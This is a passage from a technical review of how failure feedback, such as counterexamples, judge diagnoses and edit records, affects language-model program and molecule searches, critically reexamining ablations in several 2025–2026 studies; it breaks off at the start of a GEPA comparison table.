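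Some feedback falls between these categories. Running times and memory use often cannot be worked out from the code, so reporting them gives the proposer new information about the program, though not about which outputs are correct. In some searches, the evaluator scores programs on examples that the prompt does not list. A failure case then gives the proposer information that was not in the prompt, although the search has already used that example to select programs.

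If a checker adds new cases and the final programs improve, part of the improvement may come from having more examples rather than from how the prompt describes failures. A fair comparison would give two searches the same new examples and describe the failures to only one of them. A test is also no longer held out once any of its cases appears in the prompt.

### What AlphaEvolve shows its model

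AlphaEvolve's prompts could include the result of running a program, so the system could show the model some evidence of failures, although the 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues does not describe a fixed format for failure cases. The paper's example prompt might suggest that the search relies on scores alone. Even what the paper calls "LLM-generated feedback" consists of grades for qualities such as simplicity, which the system adds to the scores or uses to discard programs.

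According to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator for the commercial version of AlphaEvolve should return an overall score for the search to maximise, separate sub-scores and penalties, and "textual insights", which include details of failures for use in later prompts. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now use the system, and that the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines.

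Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* specifies that each insight has a label and a text, and recommends at most ten insights per program. One of its examples, labeled "latency_warning", reports that a program ran 3% slower on a large dataset. A user could also send the label "wrong output" with the text "For 8, expected [2, 2, 2], returned [2, 4]". Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* says insights should be specific, actionable and concise, and gives "evaluation failed" as an example of poor feedback.

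Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* states that when a program fails validation, for example because of a syntax error or a breach of security policy, AlphaEvolve does not use the failure type and logs as a search signal. They are useful only for later analysis. The evaluator gives these programs a very low score, and AlphaEvolve ignores them. A program that runs but gets some answers wrong should instead receive partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five.

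The documentation is less clear about programs that run out of time. The API reference tells users to penalize these programs severely and to send a "descriptive debug insight". If AlphaEvolve ignores every program with such a low score, that insight may never reach a prompt.

For programs that remain in the search, the insights go to the model and the scores guide selection. Whether an AlphaEvolve run used failure cases therefore depends on the evaluator the user wrote. A paper that uses AlphaEvolve as its "score-only" baseline needs to report what that evaluator returned.

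## Evidence from checkers that return counterexamples

Two 2026 studies used automatic checkers to find violations and put the counterexamples in a language model's prompt. The model wrote programs that guide a planner in one study and regular expressions in the other. Both studies reported large gains with counterexamples, but neither varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same.

### Heuristics that never get stuck

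In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had a language model write heuristic functions for planning tasks. A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the planner has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, a robot arm that can hold one block at a time rearranges stacks of blocks. A heuristic function estimates how far a state is from the goal, so lower values are better.

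Planners can use these estimates in greedy best-first search or hill climbing. Greedy best-first search keeps every state it has generated and continues from the one with the lowest estimate, so it can go back when a path turns out badly. Hill climbing moves to a neighbouring state with a strictly lower estimate and stops when there isn't one. It uses little memory and explores no alternatives, but a single misleading estimate can make it fail.

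A heuristic is "direct" if every unsolved state that hill climbing could reach from the start has a neighbour with a strictly lower value, and no such neighbour is a dead end. (In the puzzle Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner creates a dead end, because boxes cannot be pulled.) The value falls with every move, so hill climbing never visits a state twice. Since there are finitely many states, it eventually reaches the goal.

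To test a heuristic, the checker follows every improving path on each training task in turn. When it finds a state with no improving move, it stops and returns that state, its value, and the value of every state one action away. If the state is a dead end, the checker also recommends giving it an infinite value. The next prompt contains this counterexample, the task, a definition of the direct property, and all the earlier programs with their own counterexamples, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

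A task can have exponentially many improving paths, so the checker spends at most 30 seconds on each task. If it finds no violation in that time, the heuristic passes the task.

### A repair in Blocksworld

Suppose block b1 is on b2, block b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The model's first heuristic added 2 for each misplaced block and each detected deadlock, and subtracted 1 if the arm was holding a block.

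In the starting state, b1 and b3 are misplaced and the heuristic detects no deadlock, so h = 2 × 2 = 4. If the arm lifts b3, b1 still covers the place where b3 has to go, so the heuristic adds the deadlock penalty and h = 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5. Lifting b1 has the same effect. Since both available moves raise h, hill climbing stops before it has moved anything.

| State | h before the repair | h after the repair |
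|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| b3 lifted | 5 | 5 |
| b1 lifted | 5 | 5 |

The heuristic failed because it tested for deadlock differently depending on whether the arm was empty. The final version records which misplaced blocks are in each other's way. It finds that b1 and b3 block each other, so it adds the penalty at the start, which raises the first estimate to 6. The shortest solution takes six actions, so the new estimate is also exact.

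The counterexample shows that the heuristic's estimate rises no matter which block the arm lifts, which suggests that a penalty is applied one step late. A count of solved tasks would show only that the heuristic had failed somewhere.

Real counterexamples can be much larger. In one Blocksworld run, successive heuristics passed 5, 16, 17 and 73 of the 99 training tasks before their first failure. The fourth heuristic failed on a state with 22 blocks, to which it assigned a value of 38. All 13 possible moves from that state led to states with a value of 39.

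### Solved tasks and costs

Pereira and colleagues used ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, with 90 test tasks in each. Most test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. The model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each test attempt had a five-minute limit.

They mainly compared their results with an earlier method that uses no feedback. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a model write 25 heuristics independently and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. Pereira and colleagues reran this method with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the number of test tasks solved out of 900. Results for the two repair loops are averages over three runs.

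| Source of the heuristic | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard heuristic written by people | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 samples | 573 | 430 |
| Repair loop with coverage feedback | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repair loop with the direct property and counterexamples | Not reported | 623.3 |

The heuristics from the counterexample loop solved about 50 more tasks than the best of 25 samples, without any backtracking. The advantage varied by domain. In Miconic, which simulates a lift, they solved all 90 tasks, compared with 83 for the sampled heuristic under greedy search. In Blocksworld, they solved 77.3 on average, while the sampled heuristic solved all 90 with hill climbing. The sampled heuristics also did better with hill climbing in the Satellite and Spanner domains. Picking the better search method for the sampled heuristic in each domain would require hindsight,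 but it would raise the total to 611, which suggests that part of the gap came from pairing some sampled heuristics with the wrong search method.

The direct property carried over well to larger tasks. Across 2,700 test attempts, hill climbing reached a state with no improving move only once, in Floortile. About 830 other attempts ran out of time. This is slightly weaker than showing that the heuristics were direct on all those tasks, because hill climbing follows a single path and some of the attempts that timed out might have got stuck later. The timeouts also point to a gap in the checker, which passed any heuristic that led to the goal, however slowly it ran.

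The loop also generated fewer candidates than sampling, averaging 3.4 per run (101 over 30 runs) compared with 25. In eight of the domains, no run needed more than five candidates, while Floortile averaged 8.3 and Sokoban 9.

Counterexamples can't account for all of this saving. The counts for each domain imply that the first candidate passed the check in seven of the 30 runs, so the model received no counterexample in those runs. The sampling method always draws 25 candidates because it has no test for when to stop. A search that drew fresh candidates until one passed the direct check would also stop early. The number of candidates is also an imperfect measure of compute, since repair prompts grow longer as they accumulate earlier programs.

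Evaluating candidates took an average of 10.75 minutes per domain. For the sampling method, Pereira and colleagues cite 206.25 CPU-hours, about 1,150 times as long. However, 206.25 hours is exactly how long 25 candidates would take on 99 training tasks at five minutes per task, so it looks like the maximum the time limits allowed rather than a measured time. With the checker's limit of 30 seconds per task, the same calculation gives 20.6 hours. The checker probably still saves a lot of time, because it abandons a faulty heuristic at the first violation.

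### What the coverage ablation isolates

The coverage loop in the table was an ablation in which Pereira and colleagues kept the repair cycle but replaced the direct check with coverage, the number of tasks solved. After each failure, they told the model which training task the heuristic had not solved in time and how many states the planner had explored, then asked for a heuristic that would solve more tasks with greedy search.

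This loop solved 572.7 tasks with greedy search, almost exactly as many as sampling. Repeated repair alone therefore does not explain the result of 623.3. The additional solved tasks came from using the direct property, the counterexamples or the two together.

The ablation cannot isolate the effect of the feedback, because it also changed the target. One loop's prompt asked for heuristics that never leave hill climbing stuck and defined that property, while the coverage loop's prompt asked for heuristics that work with greedy search. The coverage loop's low total with hill climbing, 412.3, is therefore unsurprising. Its results also varied widely between runs. In Miconic, the average was 34 of 90 tasks, with a standard deviation of about 49.

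The coverage feedback also went beyond a number by identifying a task on which the heuristic had failed, so the model had some evidence about where to look.

A direct test of numbers against counterexamples would use the same property, definition and checker in both arms, but report only a count in one of them. In the Blocksworld run above, the prompt already stated that the heuristic was direct on 73 tasks. An experimenter could keep that number and delete the failed task, the failed state and its successors, for both the current and earlier attempts. If the search still solved about 620 test tasks, most of the gain would be due to the property, whereas a drop to about 570 would mean that most of it was due to the counterexamples.

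### Varying only the feedback

Hall and Eiers (2026) came closer to that design in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, although their model answered questions instead of writing programs. They described 65 situations involving a dialysis machine and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which actions the machine had to take. A logic solver compared each answer with a formal version of 64 safety requirements. The model could revise a rejected answer up to five times, and only the feedback on rejected answers differed between conditions.

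| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

First-attempt accuracy was between 46% and 54% in every condition, so nearly all of the difference arose during repair. Including the counterexample raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points even when the feedback already listed the violated requirements.

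However, the counterexample may have made these questions unusually easy. It was a possible state of the machine that satisfied all the requirements but contradicted the model's answer. Such a state must include the correct setting for every action the requirements force, so the model could sometimes have copied the correction from it. In program search, by contrast, a proposer that sees one corrected output must still find a general rule.

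The weaker conditions were also at a disadvantage because Hall and Eiers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose its most likely output each time. Without new information, a second attempt was likely to repeat the first. The solver that supplied the feedback also graded the final answers to the same questions, so the experiment measured successful repairs rather than performance on new cases. The feedback in every condition lacked a count, such as the number of requirements violated.

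### Learning a hidden pattern

The second program-search study used regex induction, the task of inferring a regular expression from strings labelled as matching or not matching it. For example, the pattern `(ab|ac)*` matches the empty string and any sequence of `ab` and `ac` blocks, such as `abac`, but not `aab`.

The checker, which Liu and colleagues call a teacher, has access to the hidden pattern. It converts the pattern and the model's guess into automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time, and combines them into a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the first two disagree. If there are no such strings, the guess is equivalent to the hidden pattern and the search ends. Otherwise, the teacher returns a varied selection of them with the correct labels.

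Suppose the hidden pattern is `(ab|ac)*` and the model guesses `a(b|c)`, which matches exactly one block, `ab` or `ac`. The two patterns disagree on the empty string and on every string of two or more blocks. Because `b` and `c` always have the same effect here, the teacher can return the single clustered counterexample `a[bc]a[bc]` instead of returning `abab`, `abac`, `acab` and `acac` separately. The cluster shows the model that the number of blocks matters and the choice between `b` and `c` doesn't.

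The difficulty of a pattern depends largely on its star depth, which is how deeply its repetitions are nested. `(ab|ac)*` has depth 1, while `((ab)*c)*` has depth 2. Liu and colleagues tested simple patterns over the letters a, b and c, and extended patterns with more characters and operators. They compared three methods:

- Standard prompting gives the model random labelled strings, starting with three and increasing to as many as 3,000.
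- Single inference starts with at most eight labelled strings and adds up to 250 clustered counterexamples per round, for at most 12 rounds.
- The agentic method adds reflection, in which the model explains what was wrong with its last guess, and a repair loop, which gives it up to three attempts per round.

The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run succeeded only if the final guess was exactly equivalent to the hidden pattern.

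| Patterns | Standard | Single inference | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

At the hardest of the simple levels, the three methods succeeded in 2, 15 and 24 of 63 runs. All three methods solved every pattern without repetition.

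### Better examples or better feedback

The improvement from standard prompting to single inference is mainly evidence that well-chosen examples help. The guess and the hidden pattern often give a random string the same label, in which case the string can't correct the guess, whereas every counterexample exposes an error. Standard prompting could use about as many labelled strings as single inference could use counterexamples, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

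Single inference also doesn't tell the model about its failures. It adds the counterexamples to the list of labelled strings, and the prompt contains neither the previous guess nor a statement that it was wrong. The rise from 2 to 15 successes therefore came from information the teacher drew from the hidden pattern, and it doesn't show that a model benefits from being told about its mistakes.

The component ablation comes closer to testing that. Reflection adds the previous guess, the reasoning behind it, and the new counterexamples. The repair loop works within a round and reports syntax errors and examples the latest attempt misclassified. All rows in the table include an instruction to prefer short, simple patterns, and each pattern had one run.

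| Method | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 2 | Simple, depth 3 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 85.7% | 71.4% | 61.9% | 55.6% |
| Counterexamples and reflection | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Counterexamples and repair | 95.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 100% | 85.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

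Each pattern accounts for about five percentage points, so small differences mean little. On simple patterns, reflection without repair changed the result by at most one pattern at each depth. On extended patterns of depth 2, reflection without repair raised success from 55.6% to 77.8%, but adding reflection to the repair loop lowered it from 88.9% to 77.8%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether describing past failures helps beyond supplying the counterexamples.

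Repair gave more consistent gains, but it also allowed up to three attempts in each of the 12 rounds, so a run could compare up to 36 guesses with the hidden pattern instead of 12. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra guesses.

The instruction to keep patterns simple had little effect on the final results. Removing it from the full method lowered the count by one pattern at simple depth 3 and raised it by one at extended depth 2. Liu and colleagues observed that without the instruction, the model at first wrote long, overly specific patterns, which later counterexamples ruled out.

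Clustering had a clearer effect. With the rest of the agentic method unchanged, clustered counterexamples raised success at simple depth 2 from 47.6% to 85.7% (from 10 to 18 of 21 patterns). Success rose from 52.4% to 76.2% at depth 3, and from 61.1% to 77.8% at extended depth 2. A cluster contains more labelled strings than a single counterexample, so this comparison changes the amount of information as well as its form. But grouping also shows the model which differences between strings are irrelevant, which it would otherwise have to infer from a long list.

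Answer format mattered even more in a separate test with unclustered counterexamples. When the prompt did not specify the required pattern syntax, single inference solved 14.3%, 0% and 4.8% of patterns at simple depths 1, 2 and 3. Specifying it raised success to 71.4%, 33.3% and 23.8%. Counterexamples helped little while the model kept writing patterns that the checker could not parse.

### More candidates, more tokens and other models

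Liu and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model proposed ten patterns per round. The system kept the one with the best repair score, the measure of syntax and fit that it also uses when retries run out. This variant solved 81.0%, 61.9% and 61.9% of the simple patterns at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 85.7%, 71.4% and 61.9% for single inference. Choosing the best of ten patterns by score therefore didn't improve on writing one. However, the model wrote all ten in one reply, so they may have been less varied than ten independent samples.

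Counterexamples usually saved tokens as well. At most depths above 0, single inference succeeded more often than standard prompting while using fewer tokens in total. The agentic method usually had the highest success rate but used more tokens for reflection and repair. Single inference may be the better choice for a user with a limited budget.

The agentic method beat standard prompting with every model tested, but the gains varied widely. At simple depth 3, it raised gpt-oss-120b from 19.0% to 76.2% and Qwen3-235B from 14.3% to 38.1%. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, already solved 75.0% from random strings and rose to 85.7%. This fits the idea that weaker models make poorer use of counterexamples, while stronger ones can do more without them. On harder patterns, however, GPT-5.4 still benefited a lot from the agentic method. At depth 4, it solved 85.7% with the method, compared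 with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

### The need for a checker

Both program searches depend on a checker that can find violations. In planning, the checker needs the rules of the domain and a property it can test without a solution. The regex teacher needs the hidden pattern itself. This is convenient for an experiment, but a user who already had the pattern would not need to search for it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a teacher could instead look for violations of test cases, constraints or other known properties of the target. Such a teacher would miss any fault that these did not cover.

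What a pass proves also depends on the checker. The regex teacher accepts a guess only when it agrees with the hidden pattern on every possible string. The planning checker accepts a heuristic if it finds no violation on the training tasks within the time limit. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the property on new tasks, and they suggest combining their loop with tools that could prove it for a whole domain.

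Some checkers reject a program without returning a usable counterexample, as *ExVerus* reports for failed proofs. For other goals, such as finding large cap sets, a valid but small result contains no violation for the checker to return. Pereira and colleagues write that without an informative property, their loop "degenerates to score-based ranking".

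## What happens when failure feedback is removed from a search

The planning and regex experiments changed the goal, the examples or the number of attempts along with the feedback. An ablation can avoid this problem by running the same search with and without failure feedback in the prompt. With enough runs, the difference in results measures what the feedback contributed.

Published ablations vary in how closely they follow this design. The cleanest comes from a search for molecules. Those closer to program search have more confounds or too few runs to detect a small effect.

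### Shuffled feedback in a search for molecules

Lee and colleagues tested Feedback Descent on DOCKSTRING, a drug-design benchmark. The model proposes a molecule, written as a line of text, and a simulation estimates how strongly it binds to a target protein. The score to maximise is

score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness),

where drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1. Pentane, one of the three simple molecules that start the search, has a drug-likeness of about 0.47 and therefore loses 5.3 points. In one example record its total is −1.9, which implies a binding strength of 3.4.

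Besides this total, the feedback includes the molecule's chemical properties, the docking results and similar compounds with known activity. For instance, a model can learn from pentane's record that the molecule has no rings and that its low drug-likeness lowers the total by more than its weak binding raises it.

Lee and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The first gave the model only a signal of whether its newest molecule was better than the previous one. The second gave it the usual explanations but shuffled them between pairs of molecules. The third gave no feedback and kept the best of many independent samples. The table shows the average score over six target proteins, and the results for the two proteins on which the full system's lead over the first version was largest and smallest.

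| Feedback | Average | ADRB1 | CDK2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.908 | 10.623 | 9.803 |
| Better or worse only | 8.168 | 5.863 | 9.439 |
| None, independent samples | 8.127 | 6.190 | 8.300 |
| Shuffled | 7.805 | 6.604 | 8.793 |

For scale, a molecule needs an average of 8.680 to reach the top 1% of a database of about 260,000 compounds, and 9.235 to reach the top 0.1%.

Shuffling is the strongest of these controls because it changes only which explanation is paired with which molecule. The prompt's length, chemical vocabulary and facts about known compounds stay the same, as does the search loop. If the full system did well merely because long prompts full of chemistry help the model, the shuffled version should have done nearly as well. It scored 2.1 points lower than the full system, and also lower than independent sampling.

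Independent sampling removes the loop as well as the feedback, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the better-or-worse version kept the loop and scored only 0.04 points higher than independent sampling, so the loop added almost nothing without informative feedback.

Shuffled explanations can mislead the model, so part of the 2.1-point difference may reflect that harm rather than the benefit of correct explanations. The 1.74-point gap between the full and better-or-worse versions is probably a fairer estimate of how much the text helped.

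Nearly half of that gap comes from ADRB1, and without that protein the average falls to 1.14 points. On CDK2 the gap is only 0.36 points, less than the better-or-worse version's standard deviation of 0.92. The detailed results also list 8.793 ± 0.921 both for shuffled feedback on CDK2 and for no feedback on the protein F2, which may be a copying error.

A larger limitation is that no version gave the model the numerical score without the text, so the experiment compares written feedback with a single bit rather than a scalar reward. Search guided by scores alone can perform well in this domain. GP-BO, a specialised method that applies Bayesian optimisation to molecular graphs, averaged 9.463 without any written feedback.

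Lee and colleagues also shuffled only some of the explanations, on three of the proteins.

| Protein | Nothing shuffled | A quarter shuffled | Half shuffled | Everything shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.62 | 9.28 | 10.21 | 6.60 |
| PGR | 9.62 | 9.14 | 8.92 | 8.39 |
| PPARG | 10.19 | 8.16 | 8.75 | 6.78 |

The scores do not fall steadily as more explanations are shuffled, although the paper describes the decline as graceful. On ADRB1 and PPARG, the search did better with half of the explanations shuffled than with a quarter. Chance differences between runs could explain this, in which case the table supports little beyond the contrast between no shuffling and complete shuffling. The paper also says that the search with half of the explanations shuffled still beat 99.9% of the database on ADRB1 and PGR. Its figures support this for ADRB1, by a small margin, but on PGR the search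 reached 8.92 and needed 9.26.

A separate test checked whether the proposer was using the feedback at all. A language model judge was given a new molecule and two pieces of feedback, the one the proposer had received and a scrambled alternative, and chose which one the molecule followed more closely. It picked the real feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This supports the premise that a proposer can use detailed feedback, at least in chemistry.

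Written feedback did not guarantee a good result, however. TextGrad, which also revises molecules from written criticism, averaged 7.888, below independent sampling. Lee and colleagues attribute this to TextGrad using only the latest molecule, whereas Feedback Descent keeps a history of comparisons, which seems to matter over 1,000 steps.

### Withholding a judge's comments

Two studies removed written comments from a search but kept the scores, which comes closer to testing whether a scalar is enough. In both, a language-model judge helped produce the scores as well as the comments.

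In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) searched for agent programs, the code that controls how a language model uses tools and responds to errors. The agent had to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The search had no access to the true reward, so a judge program estimated it from a record of the agent's actions. Teng and colleagues first improved the judge on clothing purchases with known rewards, then froze it and used it to guide a search on 500 other shopping tasks.

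The judge returns a score and a written diagnosis. In one case, a customer wanted an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet for under $130. The agent bought a matching rug for $100 that measured 2 by 8 feet, which earned a true reward of 0.8333. The improved judge estimated 0.8329 and identified the size as the only error. A judge with a fixed rubric estimated 0.32 and also flagged the price, which was within budget. A proposer that acted on this diagnosis might have rewritten code that already worked.

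The ablation kept the improved judge and its scores but withheld the diagnoses from the proposer, GPT-5.5. Each version had five runs of 40 rounds.

| Feedback to the proposer | Reward on search tasks | Reward on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and diagnoses | 0.6984 ± 0.0730 | 0.6869 ± 0.0613 |
| Scores only | 0.6579 ± 0.0216 | 0.6608 ± 0.0175 |

The average held-out reward was 0.026 higher with the diagnoses. With five runs and this much variation, the standard error of that difference is about 0.029, so the data are compatible with no effect. Teng and colleagues also call the gain uncertain. In their main experiment, what appears to be the same full version scored 0.7915 on the held-out tasks. That differs from its score in this comparison by about 0.10, roughly four times the apparent effect of the diagnoses.

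The proposer also still had the records of what the agent did, which it reads in the standard setup, because the ablation withheld only the judge's comments on them. GPT-5.5 may have been able to find many of the mistakes in those records itself.

The quality of the scores seems to have mattered more than the diagnoses. Teng and colleagues also ran the scores-only version without the numerical corrections that the judge had acquired during its improvement. Held-out reward fell from 0.6608 to 0.6124. This drop was larger than the one from removing the diagnoses and about three times its standard error. On the search tasks, the drop was smaller (0.021) and less certain.

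The other study, *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used a system called MADE, which turns a request into a list of yes-or-no requirements. A judge, GPT-4o, checks each candidate against the list and suggests improvements. The researchers removed the suggestions on MatPlotBench, where the model writes Python code to draw complex charts. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the judge's opinion of how closely each chart resembles a reference image.

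The system averaged 59.85 with suggestions and 54.30 with scores only. A single attempt by GPT-4.1-mini scored 46.20. From that baseline, search with scores alone achieved about 60% of the improvement, and the written suggestions added the rest. This split is rough because the setup description says a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote the candidates.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many runs they used for this ablation or how much the results varied between runs. They tested the judge and found that its scores for the same chart were highly consistent, even with added randomness. But this test does not measure how much two searches with the same settings would differ, and MADE's searches are small, with four candidates and three rounds.

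The judge also assigns the final score, so its suggestions give the proposer information about what scores highly. Some of the 5.55 points may reflect charts that fit this judge's scoring rather than better charts. A fairer test would use human graders or a second judge that gave no suggestions.

### Removing failure cases from DIO-Agent

The ablation of DIO-Agent is the closest to the claim about scalar accuracy, because the search is for programs, the score is mostly accuracy, and the feedback consists of failed inputs with their outputs. Dong and colleagues ran it on their own benchmark, IO2CodeBench, which has 125 tasks on four levels:

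- Base has 62 tasks, such as running sums, parity checks and addition in other number bases.
- Algorithm has 35 tasks, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals or finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence.
- Geometry has 18 tasks, such as finding the largest triangle among a set of points.
- Multimodal has 10 tasks with images as inputs, such as counting the disks in a picture. The program may call a separate image model.

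A hidden correct program computes the answers for each task, so nobody has to label them. For many of the Base tasks, the generator draws random sequences of three to ten elements. For the other non-image tasks, it starts with a few standard edge cases and generates the rest at random. Answers must match exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimals.

The benchmark's average is the mean of its four level scores. The first three levels are scored by the share of tasks solved, and Multimodal by the share of individual tests passed. The table shows results with one component of DIO-Agent removed at a time, as counts converted from the published percentages. The simplicity ordering is the instruction to try simple edits before complex ones, and the curriculum reveals examples in stages.

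| Version | Base (of 62) | Algorithm (of 35) | Geometry (of 18) | Image tests (of 150) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DIO-Agent | 38 | 25 | 11 | 61 | 58.63 |
| Without failure feedback | 37 | 25 | 9 | 56 | 54.61 |
| Without simplicity ordering | 38 | 24 | 9 | 53 | 53.80 |
| Without curriculum | 35 | 22 | 9 | 54 | 51.33 |
| AlphaEvolve baseline | 32 | 21 | 10 | 33 | 47.29 |

Removing failure feedback lowered the average by 4.0 points, the smallest drop of the three. Without it, the search solved three fewer of the 115 tasks without images and passed five fewer of the 150 image tests. Two of the three lost tasks were in Geometry. Because the average gives all levels equal weight, one Geometry task counts about three and a half times as much as one Base task, and these two tasks account for 2.8 of the 4.0 points.

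Dong and colleagues infer that error traces are especially useful for correcting the precise logical errors common in geometry and image tasks. The counts offer little support for this inference, since removing either of the other components also left nine Geometry tasks solved and lowered the image results at least as much as removing the traces did. The researchers do not report how much the results vary between runs, and a difference of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

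The ranking of the components is also less certain than the averages suggest. The version without failure feedback and the version without the simplicity ordering each solved 71 of the 115 tasks, and they differ by only three image tests. Only the version without the curriculum stands apart, with 66 tasks solved.

It is also not entirely clear what the ablation removed. Nothing in its description suggests that Dong and colleagues took the list of visible examples out of the prompt. If the list stayed, the ablation measured the value of pointing out failures, not of access to the examples.

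Error-grounded feedback may also cover more than the prompt. The paper describes the penalties for complexity and memorisation under the same heading but doesn't say whether the ablation kept them. If the ablation removed them too, it changed selection as well as the prompt, and the failure cases account for only part of the 4.0-point difference.

The effect might really be small, partly because most of the programs are short enough that a capable model can check eight examples by reading the code. Also, in most of the runs that failed the held-out tests, the final program passed every visible example, so the evaluator had no failures to report.

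Without failure feedback, DIO-Agent still scored 7.3 points above the AlphaEvolve baseline, so about two thirds of the full system's lead doesn't depend on failure cases. The baseline is also a poor test of scalar rewards, because its model may have received more than a score. AlphaEvolve can pass execution results to its model, and Dong and colleagues say only that the baseline's evaluator was built from the eight visible examples.

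Several published figures are also inconsistent. The text comparing DIO-Agent with 40 independent attempts gives its average as 63.66, not 58.63. A study of settings gives 64.61, which is the average of the first three levels without the image tasks, but this does not explain 63.66. For a single direct attempt on the Algorithm level, the text gives 17.00%, while the results table gives 48.57%. These discrepancies do not affect the ablation table, whose averages match its scores for each level, but they are another reason not to rely on a gap of a few points.

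### Recording which edit changed which result

Lin and colleagues removed a different kind of feedback. Their system does not report failed inputs. It records which parts of a program each edit changed and how the results moved. It builds these records as follows:

1. It divides the parent and the child into named components, which are their functions and top-level constants.
2. It lists every name whose code differs, including components that the edit added or deleted.
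3. It subtracts the parent's results from the child's, for every measure that the evaluator reports.
4. It stores the list of names together with the list of differences.

Write p[n] for the code of component n in the parent, p′[n] for its code in the child, and μ for the list of measures. The record is then the pair

C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p).

The programs in the main experiments are rerankers, which retrieve documents for a query and use a language model to rank them. Suppose an edit rewrites the retrieval function, and the share of relevant documents retrieved rises by 0.10 while the program uses 5,000 more tokens per query. The record would list both changes alongside the retrieval function, whereas a single quality score might barely change.

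Under this matching, if one edit changes both the retrieval function and the ordering function, the record attributes the whole effect to the pair, and the proposer has to guess which function was responsible. The records take little compute to produce, though, because the system extracts them by comparing code, without extra evaluations or model-written summaries.

The prompt normally shows the ten most recent records. When the search stalls, the system compares programs with the original seed program instead. An edit may lower a strong parent's score even though its lineage is far ahead of the seed, and comparing it with the seed gives the proposer a reason to continue in that direction.

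Lin and colleagues added the records to AdaEvolve, an existing search system, and did not change its rules for choosing parents. AdaEvolve's prompt already included overall scores and the score changes of the parent's earlier children. The ablation used three datasets with three runs each. The table gives ranking quality on held-out queries, from 0 to 1.

| Feedback in the prompt | Biology | LeetCode | TheoremQA | Average |
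|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores (AdaEvolve) | 0.581 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| Separate measures | 0.635 | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.382 |
| Separate measures and edit records | 0.613 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.403 |

On average, the separate measures and the edit records each account for about half of the gain, but their effects differ by dataset. The separate measures helped mainly on biology, where results varied considerably between runs, and did nothing on LeetCode. The edit records helped on LeetCode and TheoremQA but lowered the biology score. The LeetCode gain is the best supported because results there varied little between runs. On the queries used during the search, the edit records barely raised the average, from 0.448 to 0.454.

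With no components removed, the system averaged 0.346 across the benchmark's twelve datasets, compared with 0.323 for AdaEvolve, and scored higher on nine of them. On ten of the datasets, it reached AdaEvolve's final search score after a median of 31 of the 100 rounds. For this task, then, fuller records made the search faster and somewhat better, although the resulting programs used more tokens per query.

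The gain disappeared on a problem with a single score, in which the program packs 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. The system with edit records scored 2.617 and AdaEvolve scored 2.619. With only one score, the records add little to the score changes that AdaEvolve already reports. Gallego's sub-scores likewise made almost no difference where the reward already guided the search correctly.

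On a signal-processing problem with competing aims, the system with edit records averaged 0.698 and AdaEvolve averaged 0.651. The difference comes from one AdaEvolve run that scored 0.521. AdaEvolve's other two runs must have averaged about 0.716, slightly more than the system with edit records. Lin and colleagues take the result as support for the same explanation, but it is better evidence of consistency than of a higher typical score, and three runs are too few to establish either.

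### Why GEPA against GRPO is not an ablation

GEPA's lead over GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, may not be due to written feedback alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. GEPA uses reflection, in which a model reads records of how a prompt performed and then rewrites it. It also uses Pareto selection, which keeps candidates that do best on at least one example. GRPO uses only rewards and changes the model's weights instead of the prompt.

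Lee and colleagues reproduce GEPA's published results for the small model Qwen3-8B and add their own results for Feedback Descent. HotpotQA tests answering questions that need several facts, IFBench tests instruction following, HoVer tests fact-checking, and PUPA tests the protection of private information.

| Method | What it changes | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
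| Starting prompts | Nothing | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
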